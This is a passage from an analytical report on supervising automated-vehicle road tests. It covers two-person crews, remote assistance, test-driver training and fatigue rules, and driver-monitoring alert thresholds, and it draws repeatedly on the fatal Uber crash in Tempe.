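If each member of a two-person crew misses a fraction p of hazards, and a share β of those misses has a common cause while the rest are independent, the crew misses a fraction βp + ((1 − β)p)² of hazards. With p at 10 percent, this ranges from 1 percent when β is 0 to 10 percent when β is 1.

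| Share of misses with a common cause | Hazards that both people miss | Improvement over one person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10 times |
| 10% | 1.8% | 5.5 times |
| 30% | 3.5% | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1.9 times |
| All | 10% | None |

The common causes are also the better target for improvement. In the 30 percent case, halving each person's separate misses only lowers the total from 3.5 to 3.1 percent, whereas halving the shared misses lowers it to 2 percent. A developer could, for example, stagger the two people's shifts so that they are not both tired at the same time. It is harder to keep them from becoming complacent together, because uneventful laps that lead the driver to relax are likely to have the same effect on the passenger. The shared portion of misses therefore probably grows as the ADS improves.

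### When the second person can only speak

A passenger without a brake has to warn the driver, who then has to react. At Tempe, a driver coming out of the curve had 2.7 seconds to begin full braking. If a passenger had taken 1 second to notice Herzberg and half a second to shout, and Vasquez had then taken 1.5 seconds to look up, understand and brake, the total of 3 seconds would have been slightly too long. The car would have reached Herzberg's path at about 24 mph. A passenger who pressed a brake instead of shouting would have stopped the car about 76 feet short.

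At a lower speed of 25 mph, the car would have covered 110 feet in those 3 seconds and needed another 23 feet to stop, so a spoken warning at the same distance would have left more than 100 feet to spare.

Late warnings considerably reduce the benefit of a second person. If half of the passenger's warnings come too late for the driver to act, the crew in the 30 percent example misses about 6.7 percent of hazards, only a third fewer than the 10 percent a single driver misses.

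The calculation leaves out reminders to pay attention, which may be the most useful thing a passenger can say. A passenger who sees the driver pick up a phone can object before any hazard appears, when it hardly matters whether the objection takes one second or ten. This only works if the passenger is willing to correct a colleague, perhaps several times in a shift.

### The case for one person

The simplest argument for a single driver is cost, and Uber's wish to run more cars was a version of it. A developer can cover twice as many miles with the same number of employees if they drive alone instead of in pairs. But if a lone driver misses 10 percent of dangerous failures and a pair with two brakes misses 3.5 percent, the larger fleet will have nearly six times as many uncorrected failures. Even if the developer stops at the same total mileage, lone drivers will still leave about three times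 as many failures uncorrected per mile.

A second person can also be a distraction. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme run by an affiliate of SAE International, advises test crews to talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle (AVSC, 2019). Its guidance also bars the second person from using personal electronic devices while the ADS is driving. Two people who spend every shift together may find the rule on conversation hard to keep, especially on a quiet route.

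The more serious worry is that each person relies on the other. Bridges's warning about trust between colleagues in industrial plants applies here, because a driver who knows that someone else is watching may watch less carefully. In the model above, if 30 percent of misses still share a cause and either person can brake, each would have to miss about 24 percent of hazards before the pair did no better than a lone driver who misses 10 percent. If the passenger can only speak and half the warnings come too late, the figure falls to about 15 percent. The worry is therefore a weak argument against adding a second person who can brake, though a plausible one if that person can only speak.

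Clear roles should reduce the problem, and AVSC recommends that companies define who is responsible for what, partly to minimise duplication of effort. Avoiding duplication makes sense for taking notes or checking equipment, but a second person watching the road is valuable because they duplicate the driver's work. If a developer assigns the passenger only to the laptop, the driver has one less distraction but is still the only person assigned to watch the road.

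Finally, a developer that removes the second person because tests are going well and the ADS seems to need less supervision may be doing so at the worst time, as it enters Koopman and Osyk's "valley of degraded supervision".

### When early testing ends

AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle "during early-stage testing". It defines "early stage" using the US Department of Defense's nine-level scale of technological readiness. Level 7 is the demonstration of a prototype in its operational environment, and level 8 is a completed system that has passed its tests.

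The word "early" suggests that AVSC meant only some of the testing in which a developer would use a test driver. Read literally, though, the definition covers nearly all of it, since a prototype on a public road is in its operational environment. A developer could reasonably decide that the early stage ends after a certain mileage, at a certain rate of takeovers or when the engineers stop needing detailed notes, and these points could be years apart.

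The guidance is voluntary and advises developers to adapt their programmes to their own technology, so in practice the company decides whether to use a second person, and it also pays that person's wages. Pennsylvania's rule gives companies less discretion because it sets a 25 mph threshold for when a car needs a larger crew.

AVSC also recognises that test drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. It advises companies to consider this when setting working hours, and suggests that driver monitoring may become more important as the technology matures. Yet it recommends the second person only at the start, when failures are more common. Perhaps AVSC expects cameras to take over part of that person's job. A camera can detect that a driver has looked away, but it cannot replace a second person's judgement about the road ahead.

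A better test for ending two-person crews would be how well the drivers perform. The developer could require evidence that a driver working alone with the current software misses few enough failures, and check again after major updates. Collecting that evidence takes hundreds of trials, as the previous section showed, which is a reason to keep the second person for longer.

### Supervising from somewhere else

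The alternatives to the driver's seat differ in the controls they offer and the delay they add. The delays in the following table are illustrative and exclude a driver's ordinary reaction time.

| Position | What the person can do | Extra delay | Extra distance at 44 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer, brake and accelerate | None | None |
| Passenger seat, voice only | Warn the driver | 1.5 seconds | 97 feet |
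| Passenger seat, stop button | Stop the car without steering it | 0.5 seconds to reach the button | 32 feet, plus more if the car brakes gently |
| Remote office, driving controls | Steer, brake and accelerate over a data link | 0.4 seconds for the video and the command to travel | 26 feet |
| Remote office, advice only | Answer a question from the car | However long the car takes to ask | No fixed limit |
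| Following vehicle, stop signal | Stop the car by radio | Depends on the link and on what the test car hides | Varies |

When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put a human monitor in the passenger seat of its cars. The monitor replaced the test driver, so nobody sat behind the wheel. Futurism described footage from the first days in which a car tried to pull over into a space that a delivery truck was reversing into. The monitor tapped a "Stop In Lane" button on the central touchscreen, and the car stopped before hitting the truck. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* reported that many monitors also gripped a handle on the right side of their seat, which may have held emergency controls, though this was unconfirmed.

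The truck episode shows that the arrangement can work at parking speed. On a faster road, the time it takes to find a button on a screen matters more, and so does how hard the car brakes once the button is pressed. A car travelling at 44 mph needs 70 feet to stop at 0.92 g but about 129 feet at 0.5 g.

Some dangers also require steering. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a video of a car that hesitated at a junction and entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic while a monitor sat in the front seat. Stopping there would have left the car in the path of any oncoming traffic, but a test driver could have steered it out of the lane.

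A Tesla monitor has to change seats to drive the car, which can recover a stationary car but can't prevent a collision. In another incident that Futurism reported that week, a car apparently backed into a parked vehicle and then stopped while trying to get out of a tight car park. The monitor got out, walked round to the driver's seat and drove away.

A following vehicle suits test vehicles that carry only cargo and have no room for a person. Its crew can send a stop signal if the developer has installed a radio link, and can protect a stopped vehicle from traffic behind. But the crew is farther from hazards ahead, and the test vehicle might block their view. At 44 mph, a car following two seconds behind is 129 feet back, so its crew would be about 370 feet from a pedestrian who was 243 feet ahead of the test vehicle. The driver of the following vehicle also has to watch their own road, so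 a second person should supervise the test vehicle. The arrangement may then need as many employees as a two-person crew in the test vehicle, with a worse view and fewer controls.

### Remote staff

Most remote staff do a different job from a test driver. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on answers from seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Their remote staff generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. They give guidance when a car cannot proceed or when it is unclear how it should, and the ADS determines how to carry out that guidance.

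Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, explains the arrangement in most detail. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that remote specialists respond when a truck signals for help, for instance at an unusual road closure, but cannot drive it. Some of them hold commercial driving licences and used to supervise trucks from the cab. Aurora requires the truck to remain safe even if no specialist responds, for example by pulling off the motorway.

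That requirement is sensible, but it means remote assistance cannot replace a test driver. As in the takeover experiments, the person waits for a signal from the car. To catch a silent failure, a remote supervisor would have to watch the car continuously, without the sounds and vibration that someone inside it would notice. Having one person watch several cars would save money, but someone who divides their attention equally among four cars watches each for only a quarter of the time.

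Several companies told the senator's office how long signals took to travel between the car and remote staff. Waymo's average one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds. Motional reported 300 from the car to its remote office and 80 for the reply. At 44 mph, its car would travel about 25 feet before a remote person's response reached it, even if that person reacted instantly. May Mobility's delay was usually between 100 and 140 milliseconds but could reach 500, and Zoox's worst case was 333.

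These delays are short compared with the time a person needs to notice a hazard. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it knows of no established limit for remote advice. A car can also lose its connection. Several companies told the office that their cars generally pull over if they cannot reach a remote worker in time, but this works only if the car can pull over safely by itself.

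All seven companies said their cars would disregard dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on outdated video if that guidance conflicted with what was on the road. A Waymo car nevertheless passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Remote staff can therefore introduce errors as well as correct them. How often they do either is unknown, because all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

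Unlike most of the others, Tesla lets its remote staff drive, at up to 10 mph, but it gave the office no figure for delay. At that speed, a car travels only 6 feet during a delay of 0.4 seconds, but a stuck car may have less room than that. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counts five crashes in which a remote operator was in control. In one, in July 2025, the monitor aboard could not get the car to proceed, so a remote operator took over and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Lambert notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the takeovers that went well.

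### Taking the last person out

The senator asked about remote assistance, so the companies' answers do not include crew sizes for vehicles still being tested. They do show that the companies are at different stages, since Motional's cars typically still have a person supervising on board, while Aurora's driverless trucks rely on remote advice.

Tesla moved from one stage to the other within about a year. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported on 22 January that the company was starting to offer rides without monitors in "a few" of its cars. A month earlier, chief executive Elon Musk had announced tests with nobody aboard. By 20 August, the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

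The distance Tesla's robotaxis have driven without monitors has grown quickly. In July, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the total was 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). On 3 September, Tesla announced that it had passed one million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

Much depends on what Tesla counts as "notable". Even if the cars had driven the first 380,000 miles without any incident, the 3/n rule would only support 95 percent confidence that incidents happen less than about once every 127,000 miles. 380,000 miles is also far too little driving to establish how often such a car would kill someone. "Unsupervised" means only that nobody in the car is monitoring it. Tesla still has remote staff, but they can drive the car only at up to 10 mph, so they can free a stuck car but can't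 take over from an ADS that makes a mistake at 40 mph.

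## Selecting, training and scheduling test drivers

Before the Tempe crash, Uber had rules for hiring test drivers, training them and limiting their hours, and it had no reason under them to doubt Vasquez. The industry has since written much more detailed procedures, but some of them would have made little difference in her case.

### SAE's guidance for test programmes

The industry's main guidance is SAE International's document J3018. When SAE published the first edition in March 2015, no safety guidelines existed for testing prototypes on public roads. That edition assumed that a human would supervise every test, even of a Level 5 system. It gave some guidance on training test drivers, managing test programmes, recording data and releasing software. But it largely omitted the role of the backup driver, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*.

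The September 2019 edition of SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* concentrated on tests with an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". Gardner Web reports that it recommended classroom teaching, practice on simulators and closed tracks, and limits on the time between breaks. It also matched drivers' skills to the maturity of the prototype, so that drivers of early versions, which need frequent intervention, would train in emergency handling and evasive driving. Drivers of later versions may need those drills just as much, because they get less practice on the road.

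AVSC published its own procedure two months later, and SAE International incorporated it into the third edition of J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (December 2020). That edition also changed J3018 from an Information Report to a Recommended Practice. It advises companies to pair novices with experienced testers and to explain software updates to their crews. It allows engineers to adjust the software during a road test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. The edition is only 13 pages long, and SAE still calls its guidance "preliminary", but it remains current in December 2026.

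J3018 has two important gaps. The 2019 and 2020 editions exclude remote supervision because SAE thought too little was known about it to offer even preliminary guidance. SAE planned to cover it in a later edition, which has not appeared. The 2020 edition also excludes the collection and retention of data on how the prototype and its test driver perform, which SAE notes raise legal and risk-management questions. A company can therefore follow J3018 without collecting the data it would need to estimate its drivers' miss probability.

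### Choosing the drivers

AVSC begins by requiring applicants to have a valid licence, at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations in the previous three years. They must also pass a basic driving assessment and take a drug test, and a felony within the period of the background check disqualifies them.

These checks would probably not have excluded Vasquez. The NTSB found two speed-related violations in the three years before she trained at Uber, one in July 2015 and one in April 2016. Uber classed speeding as minor and accepted up to three minor violations in three years. AVSC counts "excessive speeding" as serious, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that hers was excessive. Uber's old rule was stricter than AVSC's in one respect, because it covered the previous seven years for the most serious offences, such as drunk or reckless driving.

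AVSC also wants companies to assess an applicant's "mindset" through interviews and questionnaires. A good candidate is interested in new technology without naively trusting it, and expects the system to fail. This addresses complacency more directly, but an interview shows an applicant's attitude at hiring, before they have spent months watching a car drive well. Vasquez received a performance bonus for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so managers who had watched her at work thought well of her attitude. An interviewer meeting her for the first time would have had even less evidence to judge it by.

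### Training with deliberate faults

Under AVSC's procedure, trainees start in a classroom and then drive the car manually on a closed course. They practise braking, evasive manoeuvres and defensive driving, and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping. They also drive manually in conditions like those in which the company will test the ADS. Trainees must pass a written exam and a driving test before they start work on the ADS.

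The next classes cover what each type of sensor does well and badly, so that drivers know when to trust the system less. Back on the closed course, trainees learn how the car normally behaves by watching people act out scripted movements to which the ADS's response is already known. Instructors then introduce faults, for example by setting up a situation beyond the system's abilities or running the ADS in a degraded state, and the trainee has to recognise the problem and take over. A simulator can replace the car when a scenario would be too dangerous.

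After another written test and closed-course assessment, trainees move to public roads. They may begin as passengers or as the second member of a crew, and experienced staff then check their skills in increasingly complex traffic. AVSC says companies should never inject faults on public roads.

Training continues after a driver qualifies. AVSC calls for periodic re-evaluation of driving skills and knowledge of the current hardware and software, with refresher courses for skills that drivers rarely use on the road. Drivers who break a rule or spend a long time away from testing may have to retrain. AVSC lets each company set the interval between re-evaluations. The interval matters because, by the industrial formula described earlier, practising once a year could be too little to earn any credit.

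### Briefings before and after a trip

The software may change several times between re-evaluations, so AVSC also recommends a briefing at least once a day. Operations staff tell the crew what has changed since their last test, what the ADS is known to do badly, and what route and weather to expect. The pre-trip checks start again if the crew, vehicle or trip changes.

These briefings matter because a single update can make a driver's expectations out of date. If the car now brakes later for pedestrians, a driver used to the old version might intervene unnecessarily, which is usually harmless. But after a few days the driver will have learned to wait, which is dangerous if the car doesn't brake at all.

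After the trip, the crew tells engineers about anomalies, unfamiliar situations and unplanned takeovers. A separate team reviews the unfamiliar situations, and newly discovered limitations go into the next crew's briefing. The reports only help if someone acts on them. Uber already knew about jaywalkers but did not allow for them in its software.

### Uber's course before and after the crash

Uber's old course, which lasted at least three weeks, already contained much of what AVSC later recommended. In the first week, trainees spent three days in a classroom, mostly learning company policies and values, and two days getting used to the car. In the second week, they practised emergency handling on a closed course and learned to operate the ADS. They then had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the third week, a mentor accompanied them on public roads at their home base and decided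 whether they were ready.

The replacement course also lasts at least three weeks. Trainees receive 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they operate a test vehicle in any mode, and they still have to pass written and driving tests. The clearest additions to the syllabus are fatigue management and communication between the two people in the car. Uber also introduced annual recertification and required its existing drivers to complete at least 30 more hours of training in driving skills and communication.

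Most of these changes strengthened areas that had not failed at Tempe, where Vasquez knew to watch for jaywalkers but was looking down. The communication training was more relevant, but only because Uber had gone back to having two people in the car.

### What more training can fix

A test driver can fail by not looking or by responding badly after seeing the hazard, and training mainly improves the response. Suppose a driver is looking away at the critical moment in 10 percent of the automated system's dangerous failures and mishandles 5 percent of the rest. The driver then misses or mishandles 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05), or 14.5 percent, of those failures. Perfect handling would reduce this to 10 percent. Halving the inattention, with no improvement in handling, would reduce it to 9.75 percent.

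Teaching the rules again is unlikely to halve inattention. Uber taught its phone ban in the first week of the old course, yet it caught 18 test drivers breaking the ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Some of the 18 may have misjudged the danger, but few had probably forgotten the rule.

Deliberate faults have a better chance of changing behaviour. If drivers relax because they have learned from experience that the car rarely fails, they can also learn from experiencing failures. But these failures all happen on a closed course, so a driver may reasonably conclude that the car fails on the track, where instructors make it fail, and works on the street. AVSC is right to keep deliberate faults off public roads, since a late response could kill someone, but drivers on ordinary shifts will therefore keep learning that the car rarely fails.

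AVSC also recommends frequent, random exercises that check drivers' responses and make them more aware of their own attention. These could help a driver whose mind wanders unnoticed, but would do less for one who deliberately watches television during a test drive.

### Hours and breaks

Before the crash, Uber let its test drivers drive for up to 10 hours. They had to take a 20-to-40-minute break after at most 4.5 hours, and Uber recommended a 20-minute break every 2.5 hours. It had no dedicated fatigue policy, only a memo in February 2018 reminding supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined. It later adopted a fatigue policy, limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift and required a break after 2 hours. A two-person crew can cover an eight-hour shift under these limits if both are qualified to drive and swap seats halfway.

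AVSC's baseline is a 15-minute break for every 2 hours of ADS operation, which companies should adjust for the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and how rested the driver is. It is much less definite about the length of a shift. AVSC acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for test drivers, and refers companies to federal limits for other jobs:

- 8 or 9 hours of flying for airline pilots
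- 10 hours of driving with passengers, or 11 with cargo, for commercial drivers
- 12 hours for train crews

A company may choose the rules it considers most relevant, so in principle it could let a test driver work three times as long as Uber's later limit allowed and still cite AVSC's guidance.

Even two hours may be a long time to supervise a car that needs no help. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) describes an experiment in which 20 people rode in a Ford simulator with a Level 3 system. The researchers used monotony to tire them and, based on three earlier studies, expected signs of fatigue in as little as 15 minutes. A test driver who tired that quickly would show the first signs with an hour and three-quarters of a two-hour stint left. A trained employee may last longer than a volunteer, and early signs of fatigue do not necessarily mean missed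 hazards. But *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports the same problem on a test track, using recordings of brain activity.

An operator who is awake may still not be looking in the right place. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight safety operators of a slow automated bus service in Linköping, Sweden. The operators were professional bus drivers with four days of training from the shuttles' manufacturers. Over two months, 27 percent of their shifts followed less than six hours' sleep, but they rated themselves sleepy in only 1 percent of shifts.

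In a separate part of the study, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of a shift. They missed 21 percent of appropriate glances to the left, 38 percent of those to the right and 58 percent of those to the rear. The shuttles averaged only about 8 mph, and missing a glance did not necessarily mean overlooking a hazard. But the operators knew the glasses were recording where they looked, so their habits could be worse on an ordinary day.

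Vasquez, too, was awake but not watching. She had been driving for about 45 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, so neither Uber's later limits nor AVSC's would have required a break by then. Shorter shifts would not have prevented this crash, though they are worthwhile for preventing others.

### Waymo's fatigue programme

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) is the most ambitious published plan for keeping test drivers alert. It proposes ways to prevent, monitor and mitigate fatigue during road tests. Waymo had already mentioned a fatigue programme in a general account of its safety methods (Waymo, 2020).

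CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes the five parts of Waymo's approach to managing driver fatigue. Drivers receive continuing education about fatigue and regularly complete an online survey about how alert they feel. Supervisors can respond with a break, some exercise or different work for the day. Waymo also adapts its schedules to limit fatigue within and between shifts, and monitors drivers in real time.

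The fifth part, "supplemental engagement", gives drivers small mental tasks during monotonous stretches, which either the driver or a computer can start. In an interview for Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022), Favaro gave the example of pressing a button on the steering wheel. Some tasks appear to involve questions about the weather or road conditions.

Giving a bored driver something to do is risky because participants in the complacency experiments of the 1990s missed more failures when they had other tasks. Questions about the road are safer than a tablet because the driver has to look outside to answer them. Responses to these prompts can also be used to assess the driver. Someone who ignores three in a row is probably not fit to supervise a car, regardless of their survey answers.

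Waymo drew on more than ten years of road operations to design the programme, but Favaro and colleagues present it as a proposal, and CleanTechnica's account gives no figure for how much any part reduces fatigue or missed hazards. The programme is plausible and unusually thorough, but a developer would need to collect its own results before claiming in a safety case that it makes drivers less likely to miss hazards.

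### Paper requirements and performance tests

Many of the requirements introduced since 2018 are easy to audit because they produce a document, but the document is not always evidence that the driver will respond to a hazard.

| Requirement | Typical evidence | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and record checks | Official records | Past conduct |
| Mindset screening | Interview notes | An interviewer's opinion |
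| Written exam | A score | Knowledge |
| Briefings and breaks | Signed checklists and time logs | That they took place |
| Fatigue survey | The driver's own rating | How alert the driver feels |
| Staged faults on a closed course | Response times and misses | Skill when the driver expects a test |
| Prompts during a shift | Response times and missed prompts | Alertness at work, but not hazard detection |

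A driver who regularly watches a phone can still have the first five in order. AVSC requires practical exams but sets no reaction time or maximum number of misses, so each company decides what counts as a pass.

SAE International took a step towards a common exam in July 2026 with *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), which sets out how a test driver can add an automated-driving endorsement to SAE's general certificate of driving skill. Certified examiners conduct the exam, and an outside administrator keeps the records. SAE had planned the endorsement since at least 2020, when AutoConnectedCar's *Pro Driver Standards from SAE* (2020) listed it and reported that every certificate in the series would use objective pass/fail criteria. An engineer on the SAE committee told DVIDS, in *Standardized professional driver certification a reality thanks in part to ATC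 engineer*, that drivers testing automated vehicles need to understand their own mental state and ability to stay focused.

The more failures the examiner stages, the more a pass in any such exam proves. If a candidate has to correct every one, the chance of passing is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of missing any one failure and n is the number staged, as in the earlier calculation of how many trials a developer needs.

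| Candidate's miss probability | Passes with 5 failures | Passes with 10 | Passes with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If candidates had to catch every staged failure to pass, an exam with five failures would pass a third of the candidates who miss one failure in five. An exam with twenty would fail nearly all of those candidates, but it would also fail 18 percent of the candidates who miss only one in a hundred. A company could let those who fail take a second, longer test.

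These figures are based on the assumption that candidates are as attentive in the exam as they are at work, but Vasquez had already passed Uber's driving test and would probably not have used her phone during another one.

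## Monitoring the driver's attention

A test driver who passes an exam may behave differently on an ordinary shift, so a developer also has to observe its drivers at work. Uber had the equipment to do this before the crash, because its test cars had driver-facing cameras.

### Footage that nobody watched

Uber told the NTSB that managers checked the footage at random, but acknowledged that the checks were infrequent. It kept a record only when a check revealed a violation, so it could not show how many checks it had made. This makes it hard to tell how common phone use was among its drivers. The 18 drivers it caught using phones would be 90 percent of those checked if managers had checked 20 drivers, but only about 7 percent if they had checked 250.

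The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched footage of Vasquez before the crash. On her last drive, she was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. A supervisor who checked five random moments of a similar drive would have had an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.66^5) of seeing her look down at least once, which would probably have raised questions. The supervisor would still have had to ask her why, because the phone was at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view.

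Reviewing old footage can identify a habitually distracted driver, but it can't stop the distraction as it happens. About 23.5 minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds. A supervisor alerted immediately would have had more than 20 minutes to call her and end the test.

### How a driver monitoring system works

Most driver-monitoring systems use a small infrared camera, which also works in the dark. The one in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), a simulator study, sits behind the steering wheel and takes 60 images a second. Software uses each image to estimate which way the driver's face is pointing, how far the eyes are open and where the driver is looking. A monitoring system can then sound an alert if the driver looks away from the road for longer than a set time.

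Eye tracking matters because a driver can look down at a phone while barely moving their head. More complex systems also monitor the rest of the body. In *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) fitted a Tesla with four cameras covering the driver's face, hands, posture and feet. A depth sensor measured how far the hands were from the controls, and infrared sensors measured how far the foot was from each pedal. Unlike a gaze camera, this equipment could have shown whether a driver was following Uber's rule about keeping hands and feet near the controls.

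After the crash, Uber fitted a simpler system from Nauto, a fleet-management company, with one camera facing forward and one facing the safety driver. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to their supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act. In *Autonomous Vehicle Development*, Seeing Machines advertises a similar monitor for test drivers that developers can add to an existing vehicle, with visual, audible and vibrating alerts that escalate.

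AVSC recommends that companies monitor and record the state of their test drivers. Depending on the system under test, real-time warnings should cover alertness, gaze, head position and whether the hands are on or near the wheel. If a company's system gives no real-time alerts, the company should "periodically" review its trip data to assess attention. AVSC does not say how often, so a company could follow this advice with cameras like Uber's old ones, as long as someone occasionally reviewed the recordings. Such reviews would improve on Uber's practice, but they would not have alerted Vasquez during the drive.

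AVSC also says that the monitoring system should be mature technology, not itself experimental. This requirement has become easier to meet. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a British study of heavy-vehicle fleets, reports that people in the industry had seen camera-based systems improve greatly over two to three years, partly because of regulation and consumer safety ratings. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), used to rate new cars, includes an on-road evaluation, tests of warnings and interventions, and tests with accessories that obstruct the camera's view of the driver.

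A developer cannot determine from a consumer car's good rating alone how to configure a monitor for test drivers. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a specification for Level 2 cars, discusses how to validate a monitoring system but sets no technical thresholds.

### How long a driver may look away

A threshold has to allow necessary glances. Test drivers check mirrors and side streets. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they must also monitor how the vehicle and the ADS are performing, which can involve looking at a display. A monitor that treated every glance away from the road ahead as inattention could discourage mirror checks. The shuttle operators in Linköping already missed many of the side and rear glances they should have made.

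A long threshold, however, can use up the time the driver needs to respond. Vasquez's last look down began about 6 seconds before impact, and she would have had to start full braking by about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. The table below estimates how much time an alert would have left her. Its last column uses the lognormal response times from the earlier example, in which people were watching a video when an alert sounded.

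| Alert after looking away for | Time left to start full braking | Share of drivers who would respond too late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 14% |
| 3 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 44% |
| 4 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 93% |
| 5 seconds | None | All |

These estimates are optimistic, because the people in that experiment were responding to a takeover request, whereas a driver who hears an attention chime has to look up, find the hazard and decide to brake. Vasquez took 3 seconds to resume control when the ADS alerted her that it was disengaging, about 19 minutes before the crash. With a two-second threshold, the same delay would have been slightly too long for a complete stop, although braking might still have given Herzberg time to get clear.

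Uber's later system sounded a chime after "several" seconds, so it might not have helped with Vasquez's last look down before the crash. But it would probably have sounded much earlier in the drive. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, seven of them for at least three seconds, so a three-second threshold would have produced seven alerts.

Alerts are most useful against very long looks away from the road. The driver in the earlier example had to look up within 2.5 seconds of a hazard appearing. During a 26.5-second look, the driver would see a hazard too late if it appeared in the first 24 seconds. If an alert sounded after 2 seconds and the driver looked up a second later, that period would shrink to the first half-second.

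A distracted driver can also stay below the threshold. In the test-track experiment by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, one task was to type a text backwards on a phone. Participants doing this looked up at the road about once every 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h and about once every 5.3 seconds at 30 km/h. These intervals include the time they spent looking at the road, so at 50 km/h their average look at the phone was shorter than 4.3 seconds, and a five-second threshold would miss a typical one.

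A monitor can catch this behaviour by also adding up the time a driver spends looking away. Vasquez's 34 percent averages about 20 seconds a minute. A limit of 10 seconds a minute would have caught her even if she had never looked down for more than 2 seconds at a time.

### What happens after an alert

An alert that only the driver hears works only if the driver cooperates. Informing the supervisor too, as Uber decided to do, makes repeated distraction harder to hide, but a supervisor who has to watch a video first can't prevent a collision seconds away. In a two-person crew, the passenger should also hear the alert, since they can speak to the driver immediately.

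Supervisors may also disagree about what they see. Deo and Trivedi asked five people who knew Tesla's system to watch clips of drivers and rate their readiness to take over, from 1 to 5, for every two seconds of video. One rater rarely gave more than 3, while another mostly gave between 3 and 5. For the clips all five watched, the reliability of a single person's ratings was 0.42, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 is poor. It rose to 0.58 after the researchers corrected for how strict each rater was, and to 0.87 when they averaged the five corrected ratings.

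A driver's readiness is harder to judge than whether they are holding a phone. If only one supervisor interprets each video, some drivers are likely to get a stricter reviewer than others. Written criteria would help, as would a second reviewer for serious cases.

The developer must also decide what the vehicle does if the driver ignores the alert. Super Cruise, General Motors' driver-assistance system, escalates its warnings through a light bar on the steering wheel, other visual signals, seat vibrations and sounds, and brings the car to a controlled stop if the driver still does not respond (Carrier Management, 2017).

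According to FreightWaves' *Embark CEO*, the system used by Embark, a developer of automated trucks, gave a distracted test driver five seconds of audible and visual warnings and then returned control to the driver. At 65 mph, a truck covers about 480 feet in that time. Returning control may make a daydreaming driver pay attention again, but it leaves the truck with nobody controlling it if the driver has fallen asleep.

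A controlled stop seems safer, but the car has to make it using an ADS that is still under development and that nobody is supervising at that moment. The stop may also surprise drivers behind. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

Slowing down first is a reasonable compromise. Slowing from 44 to 25 mph cuts the car's stopping distance under full braking from 70 feet to 23 and makes any collision less severe. If the driver still does not respond, the car can pull over where possible, and the test should not continue until a supervisor has spoken to the crew.

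### Why many alerts are false

Even accurate monitoring software can produce mostly false alerts if drivers are usually attentive. Suppose the software checks the driver every five seconds, and the driver is inattentive in 2 percent of these intervals. The software detects 90 percent of the inattentive intervals (its sensitivity) and correctly raises no alert in 98 percent of the attentive ones (its specificity).

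The driver is inattentive in 200 of 10,000 intervals, and the software gives an alert in 180 of those 200. It also gives a false alert in 196 of the other 9,800, so only 180 of the 376 alerts, or about 48 percent, are correct.

The driver would hear about 27 alerts an hour, 14 of them false, and might soon stop taking them seriously. Supervisors would have the same problem. If all 40 of Uber's cars in Tempe had been on the road at once, a system like this would have sent the company's 16 supervisors there more than 1,000 videos an hour to review, or about 68 each.

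The share of correct alerts also depends on how attentive the drivers are.

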